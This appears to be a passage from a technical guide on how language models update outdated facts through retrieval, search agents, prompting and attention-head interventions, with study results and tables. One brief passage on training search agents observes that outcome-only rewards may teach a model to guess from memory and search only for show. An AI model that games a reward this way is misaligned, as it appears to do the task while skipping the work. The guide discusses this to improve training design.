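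The demonstrations probably account for part of the loss. To save space, Si and colleagues put passages only before the test question, so the 16 demonstrations were plain question–answer pairs, the same ones as in the closed-book test. In the conflict test, GPT-3 kept most of its memorised answers when prompted in this format. The same kind of conflict arose with retrieval whenever GPT-3 had memorised a wrong answer and the retriever found the right one, and the demonstrations were just as uninformative. Si and colleagues did not try retrieval with better demonstrations, so nobody knows how much of the loss these would have recovered.

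Space in the prompt was limited. Sixteen demonstrations with ten 100-word passages each would add 16,000 words, while four demonstrations with one passage each would add only 400.

### Telling retrieval failures from reading failures

Recall and accuracy together show which part of a system to improve. Suppose a system answers 300 test questions. The retriever finds the answer for 240, and the model gets 180 of those right, plus 12 of the other 60. The overall score is 192 out of 300, or 64%.

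A perfect retriever would raise the number of correct answers to about 225, because the model answers three-quarters of the questions correctly when it has a good passage. With the retriever unchanged, a model that used every good passage would reach 252, so the prompt needs work before the retriever does. If the retriever had found only 120 answers and the model had used 110 of them, the retriever would need work first.

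### Retrieving only for some questions

A retrieved passage can also lead a model to replace a correct memorised answer with a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* by giving text-davinci-003 only the top Contriever passage for each PopQA question.

| Without passage | With passage | Share of questions | Top passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
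| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of seven percentage points. Almost all the new errors occurred when the retrieved passage didn't contain the answer. The passage did contain it for 42 of every 100 questions, and text-davinci-003 failed to give it for 6.8 of those, or about 16%. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, which used Natural Questions and ten passages, code-davinci-002 failed to give a retrieved answer at least 37% of the time. The two tests differ in model, questions, number of passages and scoring, but the comparison suggests that GPT-3 models could use a retrieved answer much more reliably than that experiment indicates.

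The gains came mainly from obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, text-davinci-003 got 19% right from memory, barely more than the 15% or 16% that far smaller models got. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with Contriever did better than text-davinci-003 alone. For famous subjects, answering from memory worked as well as retrieval or better.

Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved passages only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of question, such as directors or birthplaces. The best version, which also let the model write its own background text for some questions, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It also halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little, since they needed a passage for almost every question.

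The popularity rule is a poor guide to facts that change. Few subjects get more page views than the British monarchy, so the rule would skip retrieval for questions about the current monarch, which an older model confidently answers with outdated information. PopQA doesn't reveal this problem because it consists mostly of facts that stay the same, such as who directed a film. A system meant to correct outdated answers should retrieve for every question about an office holder, a price, a record or a law, however famous the subject. Adding passages to the prompt also costs much less than it did in 2022, and current models usually trigger searches themselves.

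### How many passages, and in what order

Adding more passages to the prompt raises recall but also adds text that doesn't answer the question. A second ranking step allows a wide search while keeping the prompt short. The retriever fetches 50 or 100 candidates, and a slower model, called a cross-encoder or reranker, takes the question and each candidate together as input and scores the pair. This is a better test of whether a passage answers the question than comparing two separately computed vectors. But the reranker has to run once per candidate, so it would be far too slow for 21 million passages.

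Izacard and colleagues tested reranking on BEIR, a group of retrieval tasks from different fields. They used nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant passages come near the top of the first ten. A small reranker raised the average score from 43.0 to 48.6 for BM25, and from 46.6 to 50.2 for a version of Contriever with extra training on labelled searches. On Natural Questions, BM25's score rose from 32.9 to 53.3. But on a set about finding arguments for debates, reranking lowered it from 36.7 to 27.1, probably because the reranker was trained on ordinary search questions.

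Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed. In *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese test built from search-engine queries, reranking BM25's top 50 passages raised one ranking score from 21.0 to 56.8. Another score, apparently recall at 50, stayed at 70.0 because reranking only changed the order of the 50 passages. A dense retriever had a relevant passage among its candidates for 91.3% of the queries.

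There is less evidence about the order of passages in the prompt. Izacard and colleagues remark that question-answering models can process hundreds of documents and ignore their ranking, but they meant models trained specifically for that. It is safer to test a prompted model on the same questions with the best passage first, with the best passage last, and with the passages in random order. If the scores differ by more than the margin of error, the order matters for that model. A sensible first attempt is to rerank 50 candidates, keep five and put the best one closest to the question.

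### Keeping the collection up to date

Adding a new document doesn't remove the old ones. After Elizabeth II's death, a collection may contain one article about the succession and hundreds that describe her as queen, and the retriever may well return the older ones. The model would then give the old answer because the evidence in its prompt supports it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, deal with this when a document arrives, before anyone asks a question. Their method, ERASE, stores single facts as sentences, each with a dated record of when it was true. For every new document, it goes through these steps:

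1. Find the stored facts most similar to the document.
2. Ask a language model whether the document supports each fact, has no bearing on it or makes it false.
3. Mark the false facts as no longer true and, where possible, rewrite them. "Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland" becomes a sentence about Charles III.
4. Extract the document's own facts and add them.

The rewriting step is useful because an article about the succession may never mention Scotland. If this step updates the fact about Scotland in advance, the answering model doesn't have to infer it from the succession. GPT-3 did worst on this kind of inference in the tests of ripple effects.

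Li and colleagues tested ERASE on invented conversations and on 1,409 questions about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024, with 1,149 news articles as the source. Compared with ordinary retrieval, ERASE raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points for Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 points for Llama-3-8B. The questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options were answers that had been true at another time, so the test measures whether a system confuses outdated facts with current ones. ERASE showed no clear gain on conversations in which a change had to be inferred from several remarks.

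ERASE must call a language model for every new document, and an error in interpreting a document can replace a true fact with a false one. The dated records make such errors easier to find. Keeping the original documents and recording which one changed each fact also helps. For a small collection with known owners, such as a company handbook, deleting the old version when the new one arrives is easier and safer.

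### Models that search for themselves

One search is often not enough for a two-step question, because the second query depends on the answer to the first. Current systems let the model write its own queries. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a format in which the model puts a query between a pair of tags and stops. The surrounding program runs the search and inserts the results, and the model then either writes another query or answers. Models in this study averaged about two searches per question on five question sets.

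Harder tasks, such as BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find on the web, take many more searches. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a new Arabic-centred model, describes a version of this test with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The model has one tool for searching, another for reading a full document, and up to 100 turns. In the open-web version, when the text reaches 95,000 tokens, the program deletes all earlier searches and their results, and the model continues. If the model hasn't written down an important finding by then, it has to search for it again or rely on what it memorised in training.

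The retriever still matters when the model writes the queries. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the fixed collection, used each full question as the query. The top five results from BM25 contained 1.2% of the documents needed as evidence, and those from Qwen3-Embed-8B, a much larger dense retriever than DPR, contained 14.5%. One search is not enough for such questions, since even the better retriever missed most of the evidence.

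BM25 did so badly partly because of how it handled long documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document raised BM25's recall by a relative 64% and nearly doubled the accuracy of an agent that used it. In *SAGE* (2026), which used a different collection, BM25 beat the dense retrievers. Which method works better for agents may therefore depend on how long the documents are and whether both methods indexed all of the text.

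### How models learn to search

Reinforcement learning is now a common way to teach a model when to search and what to search for. The model attempts each question several times, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *LOTAPO* (2026) credits the Search-R1 system with showing that rewarding correct final answers alone can teach a model to search in several rounds, without examples of good searches to imitate.

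A reward for the final answer doesn't show which searches helped. If a model makes four useless queries and one good one before answering correctly, training reinforces all five. Several methods from 2026 therefore add a reward for individual turns. *TRACE* (2026) gives the final answer a weight of 1.0 and the estimated contribution of each turn a weight of 0.2. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports better overall performance with intermediate rewards, but the results depend on which signal the developer rewards and at which step.

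Other developers first fine-tune models on records of successful searches. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) did this for questions that involve images as well as text. Fine-tuning raised an open model's average score from 43.9% to 50.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.4%.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that recalls the answer and runs one search without using the result gets the same reward as one that finds the answer in a document. This matters for updating because training may teach the model to guess first and search afterwards if many of the questions concern facts it already knows. Using training questions about facts newer than the model's cutoff would avoid this.

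### Accuracy with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search adds is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) did this with French trivia and two small models. *Search From the Start* (2026) used FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change at different speeds, to make the same comparison for a very small model with search built into its training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared much larger models with and without search on BrowseComp, and counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

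| Question set | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| FreshQA | QueryLM, 400 million parameters | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% |

On French trivia, Qwen knew slightly less than Llama but gained far more from search, perhaps because it is newer and had more training in using tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro knew less than half as many answers as MiniMax M2.5 but nearly caught up with it when both could search. How much a model knows is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do with search.

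The FreshQA results are less encouraging for updates. With search, the small model correctly answered 34.6% of questions about facts that never change, 17.8% about slowly changing facts and 9.1% about fast-changing facts. Users need search most for fast-changing facts, but many web pages still give outdated answers about them. However, a model this small is too weak to represent current systems, and the margins of error are about five points or more.

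Large models have much less trouble with simple questions. Models that can use tools score almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions designed to test memory. The paper advises against using the set with tools.

Search also narrows the differences between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models closed-book on one set of questions and with a search tool on another. Closed-book scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, and search scores from 60.0% to 83.8%. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% closed-book and 67.9% with search, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. Because the question sets differ, subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the gain from search. Still, a cheap model with a good search tool may be enough for an application that mostly looks things up.

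### Searches that start from memory

Search agents rely on memory more than one would infer from their scores. LiveBrowseComp examined where the important information in each query first appeared. For every model analysed, more than half of the queries contained a name or idea that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found. A model can guess the answer and then search for confirmation, which works well if the guess is right.

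LiveBrowseComp tested what happens when a search can't confirm the right answer. It removed all documents supporting that answer from the fixed collection and let six models search the rest. They solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could recall many of the answers before searching, but gave them up after searching documents that didn't support them.

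Some of the models may have declined to answer because they found no evidence, which is what many users would want. Others presumably took a wrong answer from one of the misleading documents. The scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so anyone repeating the test should count refusals separately.

Models also did not always use the evidence they found. After a model found a supporting document, the document's content appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This measure doesn't count evidence that a model uses later, but the result resembles the gap between recall and accuracy in the GPT-3 experiment.

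LiveBrowseComp then introduced 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact less than 90 days old. No model answered more than 2% of them without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People who tried both sets solved about the same share of each (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The drop is therefore a fair estimate of how much memorised knowledge had raised the models' BrowseComp scores.

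This result is a reason to test systems on recent facts, because a model that does well on an older set of questions may have remembered the answers and used the search tool only to check them. The questions here are deliberately difficult, though, and an agent asked for a simple fact such as the current British monarch will nearly always find the answer.

Models sometimes recall web addresses too. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 220 investment research tasks and measured how often they tried to open a page on a site that had not come up earlier in the session. Claude Fable 5 did this in 26.7% of its attempts. The rate was about half that for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and below 5% for the others, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which never did so in 1,093 attempts.

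Web addresses that models wrote from memory failed much more often than those found by search, either because the page didn't exist or because the site blocked automated visits. Each failure used up tokens and left an error message in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues may undercount addresses written from memory, because they count an invented address as found by search if its site had already appeared.

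Recalling addresses did not prevent good results, however. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the nine models, at 49.2%, and used only 16.6 tool calls per task, compared with 46.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second. Many of the recalled addresses were on sites where an analyst would also look first, such as that of the US securities regulator. Going straight to an official source can be better than searching for it, provided the program checks that the page opened and sends the model back to search if it didn't.

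The tools made as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20.7% with only its built-in web search and 43.5% with six tools, including separate ones for company filings and share prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 30% either way. Before replacing a model that misses recent facts, a developer should check some of its searches to see whether its tools could have reached the right document.

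## Why a model keeps its old answer despite the evidence

Even when a search finds the right document, the model may still give its memorised answer. The cause can be the model's training, the passage, the rest of the prompt or how firmly the model has stored the fact. These failures look the same in the output but need different fixes, so it helps to find the cause before changing anything.

### Check that the failure is real

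A model should rarely keep a wrong answer when the prompt contains one relevant document and an instruction to answer from it. In Kortukov and colleagues' test with real documents, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases on average, Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 3.5%. A much higher rate points to a fault in either the system or the measurement.

Poor scoring alone can inflate the share of old answers a model appears to keep several times. When Kortukov and colleagues switched to exact match and dropped their filter for genuine conflicts, the share Llama2-7B kept on Natural Questions rose from 1.4% to 7.3%. The test now included correct answers that had been counted as errors because of their wording, such as "three" instead of "3", and the model had no reason to change them. They also read 100 of Mixtral's answers that counted as neither retained nor updated, and found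 that 42 had the wrong format and another 23 were correct.

### Training that rewards recall

Some models learn in training that passages are unreliable, as T5 did when its training passages often lacked the answer. The question set also affected how often T5 kept its memorised answers. The models that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on NewsQA kept theirs up to 75% of the time, compared with 20% for Natural Questions.

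Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that encodes each passage separately and then uses all of them to write the answer. They replaced the answer in every retrieved passage and varied the number of passages in training and in the test.

| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Memorization ratio, Natural Questions | Memorization ratio, TriviaQA |
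|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The model trained on 50 passages relied little on memory even when the test gave it only one. Reliance on memory therefore depended on the training rather than on the amount of evidence in the test. On Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the right answer for 48.5% of the questions, so a model trained on one passage had to recall the answer about half the time. With 100 passages the figure was 88.7%, so the model could usually copy the answer from them.

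Forcing a model to copy its answer from the passage doesn't fully solve the problem. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that could answer only by selecting a span of the passage, in which they had replaced the original answer with a substitute. The model almost never gave the memorised answer, but on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage, it selected something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time.

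This cause is easiest to recognise in a model fine-tuned to answer questions, because the training data are available. If the model keeps its old answer mainly on questions from those data and updates readily on new ones, fine-tuning is probably the reason, as it was for T5. Prompting may not overcome a tendency this strong, and further training on altered passages works better.

### A passage that does not fit together

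A model may also keep its answer because the passage looks wrong. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 often stuck to their memorised answers when a program had only swapped the name in a passage, even though the prompt told them to follow the evidence. Models kept their answers much less often when the false passages were fluent. With two such passages in the prompt and none supporting the memorised answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM2.

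Even fluent passages did not always change the model's answer. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, Vicuna-7B still had a ratio of 44.9% against two false passages. The model has to work out what the passage implies for the question, so some of these failures may be reading errors that happen to match the old answer. With only two possible answers, a guess would match it half the time.

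The effect is clearest when the replacement is absurd. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with the name of a person, place or organisation, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It accepted absurd replacements more readily when the original answer was a name. On familiar questions, it also adopted famous people's names more often than obscure ones. A correction that introduces a little-known person may therefore need clearer evidence than one that introduces a famous person.

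Another kind of passage contradicts the old answer without supplying a new one. Chen and colleagues edited sentences so that a team that "won" its division now "did not win" it, or "will win" it. When they changed every sentence containing the answer in all 100 passages, the model still gave that answer on 71% of questions after negation and 87% after the change to the future tense. Its output seems to have depended on which names or dates of the right type were in the passages, and little on the verb. Models trained to follow instructions probably handle negation better, but the result is a good reason to write corrections in positive form, because a notice that "Jones no longer heads the department" repeats the old name and leaves out the successor.

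Tests with synthetic passages tend to overstate how often models keep a memorised answer despite the evidence in real use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models ignored real retrieved documents less often than synthetic ones. They used documents more when the text resembled the query, and used long documents less faithfully.

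Replacing the passage with one plain sentence that states the new answer tests whether the passage is at fault. If the model then updates, it can change its answer, but it either did not find the evidence in the original wording or did not use it.

### The old answer is in the prompt too

Real documents often mention the outdated answer next to the current one. Kortukov and colleagues checked the source pages for FreshQA questions whose answers change over time, and found that 23% to 33% of the pages contained the model's memorised answer, depending on the model.

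A model is more likely to keep its old answer if the document in the prompt mentions that answer. When Llama2-7B kept its old answer, the document contained it in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all documents in the test. Kortukov and colleagues then added the memorised answer to the prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its old answer from 1.4% to 12.5%, and the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 1.7% to 3.3%. The models might also have sometimes answered with a random name placed in the same position, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with memory.

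Removing the old answer from the documents halved the share of answers that Llama2-7B retained on Natural Questions, to 0.7%, but did not increase correct updates. The model gave other wrong answers instead, which suggests that it already had trouble reading these documents.

A model is much more likely to keep its old answer when a whole passage in the prompt supports it. Xie and colleagues gave models different mixtures of passages that supported the memorised answer and passages that contradicted it. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA.

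| Supporting passages | Conflicting passages | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

A single supporting passage raised GPT-4's ratio from 8.9% to 50.3%, even though two passages contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A model that only counted passages would score 33% in this test, so ChatGPT and Llama2-7B show no bias there. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT leans slightly towards the new answer, but all three models favour memory when there are two on each side. The tests may exaggerate the preference, because each model had written a supporting passage itself, in words that presumably suited it. Small differences also mean little, because GPT-4's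 ratio is 61.9% elsewhere in the study for what seems to be the same one-against-one test.

For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than memory. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. The same change raised PaLM2's ratio from 38.6% to 72.2%. Order had little effect on GPT-4, and ChatGPT was slightly more likely to follow whichever passage came first. On StrategyQA, order made almost no difference to Llama2-7B, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

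Similar conflicts arise in longer lists of search results. Chen and colleagues gave a model 100 passages and changed the answer in a random half of the relevant ones. On Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Changing a random quarter of the relevant passages altered about 8% of the answers, while changing the top-ranked quarter altered about 30%. When they changed all the relevant passages except the three that the model attended to most, an average of about 14 changed passages, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time. A few outdated documents at the top of the results can therefore outweigh many current ones below.

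Irrelevant passages cause different errors. Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one passage supporting each answer, then raised the number of irrelevant passages from one to three. The share of memorised answers fell from 63.5% to 58.9%, while the share taken from the irrelevant text rose from 2.6% to 13.1%. Off-topic results in a prompt will therefore mainly increase the answers in the "other" column.

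A developer can test for this cause by deleting the passages or sentences in the prompt that contain the old answer or its aliases, then running the question again. If that fixes many failures, the collection needs cleaning or the retriever needs to rank newer documents higher. Deleting sentences is safe as a test, but doing it permanently is risky because some of them also contain the new answer, as in "Charles III succeeded Elizabeth II".

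### Famous facts, and answers the model has already given

In 2026, Jeripity Venkata used 8,970 calls to five models to measure how a subject's fame and a model's earlier answer affect updating. The study divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. The models first answered without a document. They were then given a false statement in three ways: on its own, in a message that also reminded them of their earlier answer, and in the second turn of a conversation whose first turn contained the question and their answer. The table shows how often they followed the false statement.

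| Model | Statement alone | With a reminder | After an earlier turn | After an earlier turn, least-known subjects | After an earlier turn, best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
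| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude followed nearly every statement when it appeared alone, whatever the subject. When an earlier turn contained their own answer, they resisted more than a quarter of the statements about the best-known subjects. Adding that turn barely changed Gemini's results. Even without it, Llama followed 94.7% of the statements about the least-known subjects but only 72.0% of those about the best-known.

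DeepSeek appears to update least often, but about a quarter of its replies after an earlier turn gave neither its own answer nor the one in the evidence. It kept its own answer in about 21% of replies, or 28% of those that gave one of the two answers (the memorization ratio). Some of the replies that didn't update were hedged, which a firmer instruction might fix.

The earlier answer may not explain the whole drop. Only the second-turn prompt included a notice that a new source disagreed, and that notice alone could make a model more suspicious. The best-known group also started at only about 2,900 page views a month, so it mixed famous subjects with ones that most people have never heard of. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect of fame without any earlier answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's memorization ratio reached about 80% on the most popular questions.

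In the version with a reminder, Llama followed the statement more often when its own answer had been wrong (83.0% of the time) than when it had been right (56.6%), which is encouraging for correcting mistakes. The other models showed no clear difference. Llama's result may not extend to outdated answers, which a model has usually memorised firmly.

Asking the same question with the same passage in a new conversation shows whether the model kept its old answer because it had already given it. If the model then updates its answer, the system should retrieve the evidence before the model's first attempt, or leave that attempt out of later prompts. Search agents that start from a guess may have a related problem, but this experiment did not test them.

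### Facts that have changed over time

Models seem to adopt new answers less readily for facts that change, which are the ones people most want to update. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that nobody had edited in Wikidata, facts that had been edited several times, and disputed claims that Wikipedia editors had changed back and forth. For the first two kinds, it paired each question with a real passage and with a copy in which a similar name replaced the answer.

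| Kind of fact | Outcome | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Changed to the passage's answer | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Unedited | Kept its own answer | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Edited | Changed to the passage's answer | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Edited | Kept its own answer | 9.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Disputed | Changed to the passage's answer | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Disputed | Kept its own answer | 9.4% | 6.5% | 7.4% |

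Marjanović and colleagues favour the explanation that training texts support several competing answers to such questions, and the passage has to overcome all of them. The table only partly fits this. The share of updates was 17 to 19 points lower for edited facts than for unedited ones, but the share of retained answers was at most three points higher. Other answers made up most of the difference. The model may have recalled a different old answer, or picked the wrong name from a passage that listed several.

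The number of edits was the best single predictor of how much a passage changed Llama-2's answers, with a correlation of −0.27. Popularity had a correlation of only 0.10. The model's uncertainty before it was given the passage had almost no correlation, so an uncertain model is not necessarily easy to update. All the predictors together explained about 14% of the variation. All three models had 7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for larger ones.

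Jeripity Venkata found the reverse on PopQA, where page views predicted resistance and edits did not. The two results are compatible because Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to the subject's Wikidata entry, including edits to unrelated facts, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the fact in question. PopQA also contains few facts that change.

It helps to score office holders, records and prices separately from fixed facts. If the changing facts have more "other" answers, listing the names the model gives can help explain why. Former holders of the post suggest competing memories, and names from the passage suggest misreading.

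### Do larger models hold on to their answers more?

Comparisons between small and large models give conflicting results.

| Test | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on familiar questions, Longpre and colleagues | Memorization ratio | Below 15% (60 million parameters) | At least 50% (11 billion) |
| GPT-3 on altered passages, Si and colleagues | Memorization ratio | 26.9% (6.7 billion) | 11.0% (175 billion) |
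| Llama2 on real documents, Kortukov and colleagues | Retained share | 1.6% (7 billion) | 2.0% (70 billion) |
| Llama2 with the old answer added, Kortukov and colleagues | Rise in retained share | 7.9 points (7 billion) | 4.8 points (70 billion) |

Larger models keep their old answers more often partly because they have memorised more. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that memorised answers became more common with size across 31 models, but some of the small models had never learned the facts. GPT-2, for instance, could not name the author of any book in the test.

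Suppose a small model can correctly answer 300 of 1,000 questions from memory and keeps 20% of those answers when the prompt contains a conflicting passage. It would keep 60 answers. A large model that can correctly answer 800 from memory and keeps 10% of them would keep 80. Measured over all 1,000 questions, the large model appears more resistant to the evidence, although it is only half as likely to keep any given memorised answer.

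Better reading ability helps a model update its old answer. Augenstein reports that larger models use context better on average, though a small model with the right technique can beat them. Of the two GPT-3 models, the larger gave fewer memorised answers and fewer "other" answers. However, Xie and colleagues found that the larger Llama2 and Vicuna models resisted name-swapped passages more than the smaller ones did, perhaps because they were better at detecting that the edited text was incoherent.

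The rest of the difference between T5 and GPT-3 probably comes from their examples. T5's training often rewarded recall, while GPT-3's demonstrations always favoured the passage. Neither result establishes a general rule about model size. A larger model is usually no harder to update when the passage is readable and the prompt makes clear which source to use, and the Llama2 results on real documents show how small the difference between sizes can be.

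### Working through a set of failures

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers it has wrongly kept. Longpre and colleagues report that when T5 gave the original answer to an altered training question, its confidence was lower than before the alteration in only 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in every passage and found that confidence in the original answer fell for 74% of TriviaQA questions but only 52% of Natural Questions. Changing the prompt and seeing which answers change is more informative.

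Suppose a system keeps its old answer on 40 of 300 test questions, and running the same prompts again gives the same 40. If some answers had changed by chance, the number of such changes would have to be subtracted from each of the gains below.

1. Read all 40. Six turn out to be scoring errors, which leaves 34.
2. Run those in a new conversation, without the model's earlier answers. Ten now update.
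3. Delete outdated passages and mentions of the old answer from the other 24 prompts. Twelve more update.
4. Replace the evidence in the remaining 12 with one plain sentence. Eight update, so the model had trouble with the original passages.
5. Try counterfactual demonstrations on the last four. If these fail too, the memories may be unusually firm, or the model's training may favour recall.

The changes are cumulative, so an answer that updates at step 3 may also have needed the new conversation. Running each change separately on all 34 questions shows whether it did, and takes about a hundred calls.

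## Changing decoding or training when a prompt is not enough

A model may keep its old answer even when the prompt includes a clear passage, a firm instruction and counterfactual demonstrations. The operator can then adjust parts of the network, change the scores used to pick each token, or train the model further. These methods require access to the weights or at least the full output scores, so they suit open-weight models but not services that return only text.

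### Attention heads that carry one answer or the other

Each layer of a language model has an attention part as well as a feed-forward part. The attention part brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It is made up of units called heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 of them across all its layers. Researchers can switch a head off or scale its output up or down, then measure how the probabilities of the two competing answers change.

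In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave language models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Some attention heads made the memorised answer, "Warsaw", more likely, while others favoured "London". Scaling a single head could raise the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88%.

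Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, call the two groups memory heads and context heads. In the models they examined, information about the question reached the last position first. Then, in the middle and later layers, memory heads brought in the stored capital and context heads copied the one in the prompt. Their method, PH3, measures each head's contribution in three runs:

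1. Run the model on the prompt with the false capital and record every head's output.
2. Replace the false capital with a meaningless token and record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but give one head its output from the second. The change in the two answers' probabilities is that head's contribution.

PH3 switches off the attention heads that make the model less likely to answer from the passage. This raised the share of answers taken from the passage, averaged across eight models, from 50.3% to 88.8%.

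Prompting sometimes worked better than PH3. With GPT-2 XL, an instruction raised the share of answers that gave the false capital from the prompt to 87.5%, PH3 raised it to 68.9%, and the two together raised it to 95.1%. But when the false capital appeared in a longer document, Llama2-7B followed it 2.2% of the time with the instruction, 73.4% with PH3 and 85.3% with both. Jin and colleagues warn that a model may lose other abilities when PH3 removes the heads, but they did not test this.

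A head's role also depends on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this on ParaConflict, a collection covering six kinds of facts. In the small model Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a false capital stated in one sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the same false capital, removing two of these heads lowered its probability instead, by 13 and 17 percentage points. Choosing which heads to remove using single sentences could therefore make the model worse at following paragraphs, which retrievers usually supply.

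Removing more heads can also help less than removing a few. When the goal was the opposite, to restore the true capital despite a false paragraph, removing the best head raised the true capital's probability from 3% to 12%. Removing the best three raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%. Later heads work on the output of earlier ones, so each removal can change what the remaining heads do.

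The paper's method, JuICE, is designed to avoid both problems. It keeps only heads that help, or at least do no harm, in every type of conflict tested. It then runs the model twice, saving the heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second.

Even so, developers should choose and test heads on the prompts their system will use. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers taken from the false statement rose from 29% to 93%, while in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models it fell by 28 to 39 percentage points.

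Conflicts between made-up facts may also be easier to fix than conflicts involving real ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* studied models trained on two contradictory versions of a fact and given no passage in the prompt. Replacing their attention outputs with those from a model trained on only one version changed the answer in 59% to 67% of invented cases for three of the four models, but in only 27% to 43% of cases built from real facts.

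### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step that turns a model's scores into text. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score, and a program picks a token with a high one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, adjust the scores first:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with passage − a × score without passage

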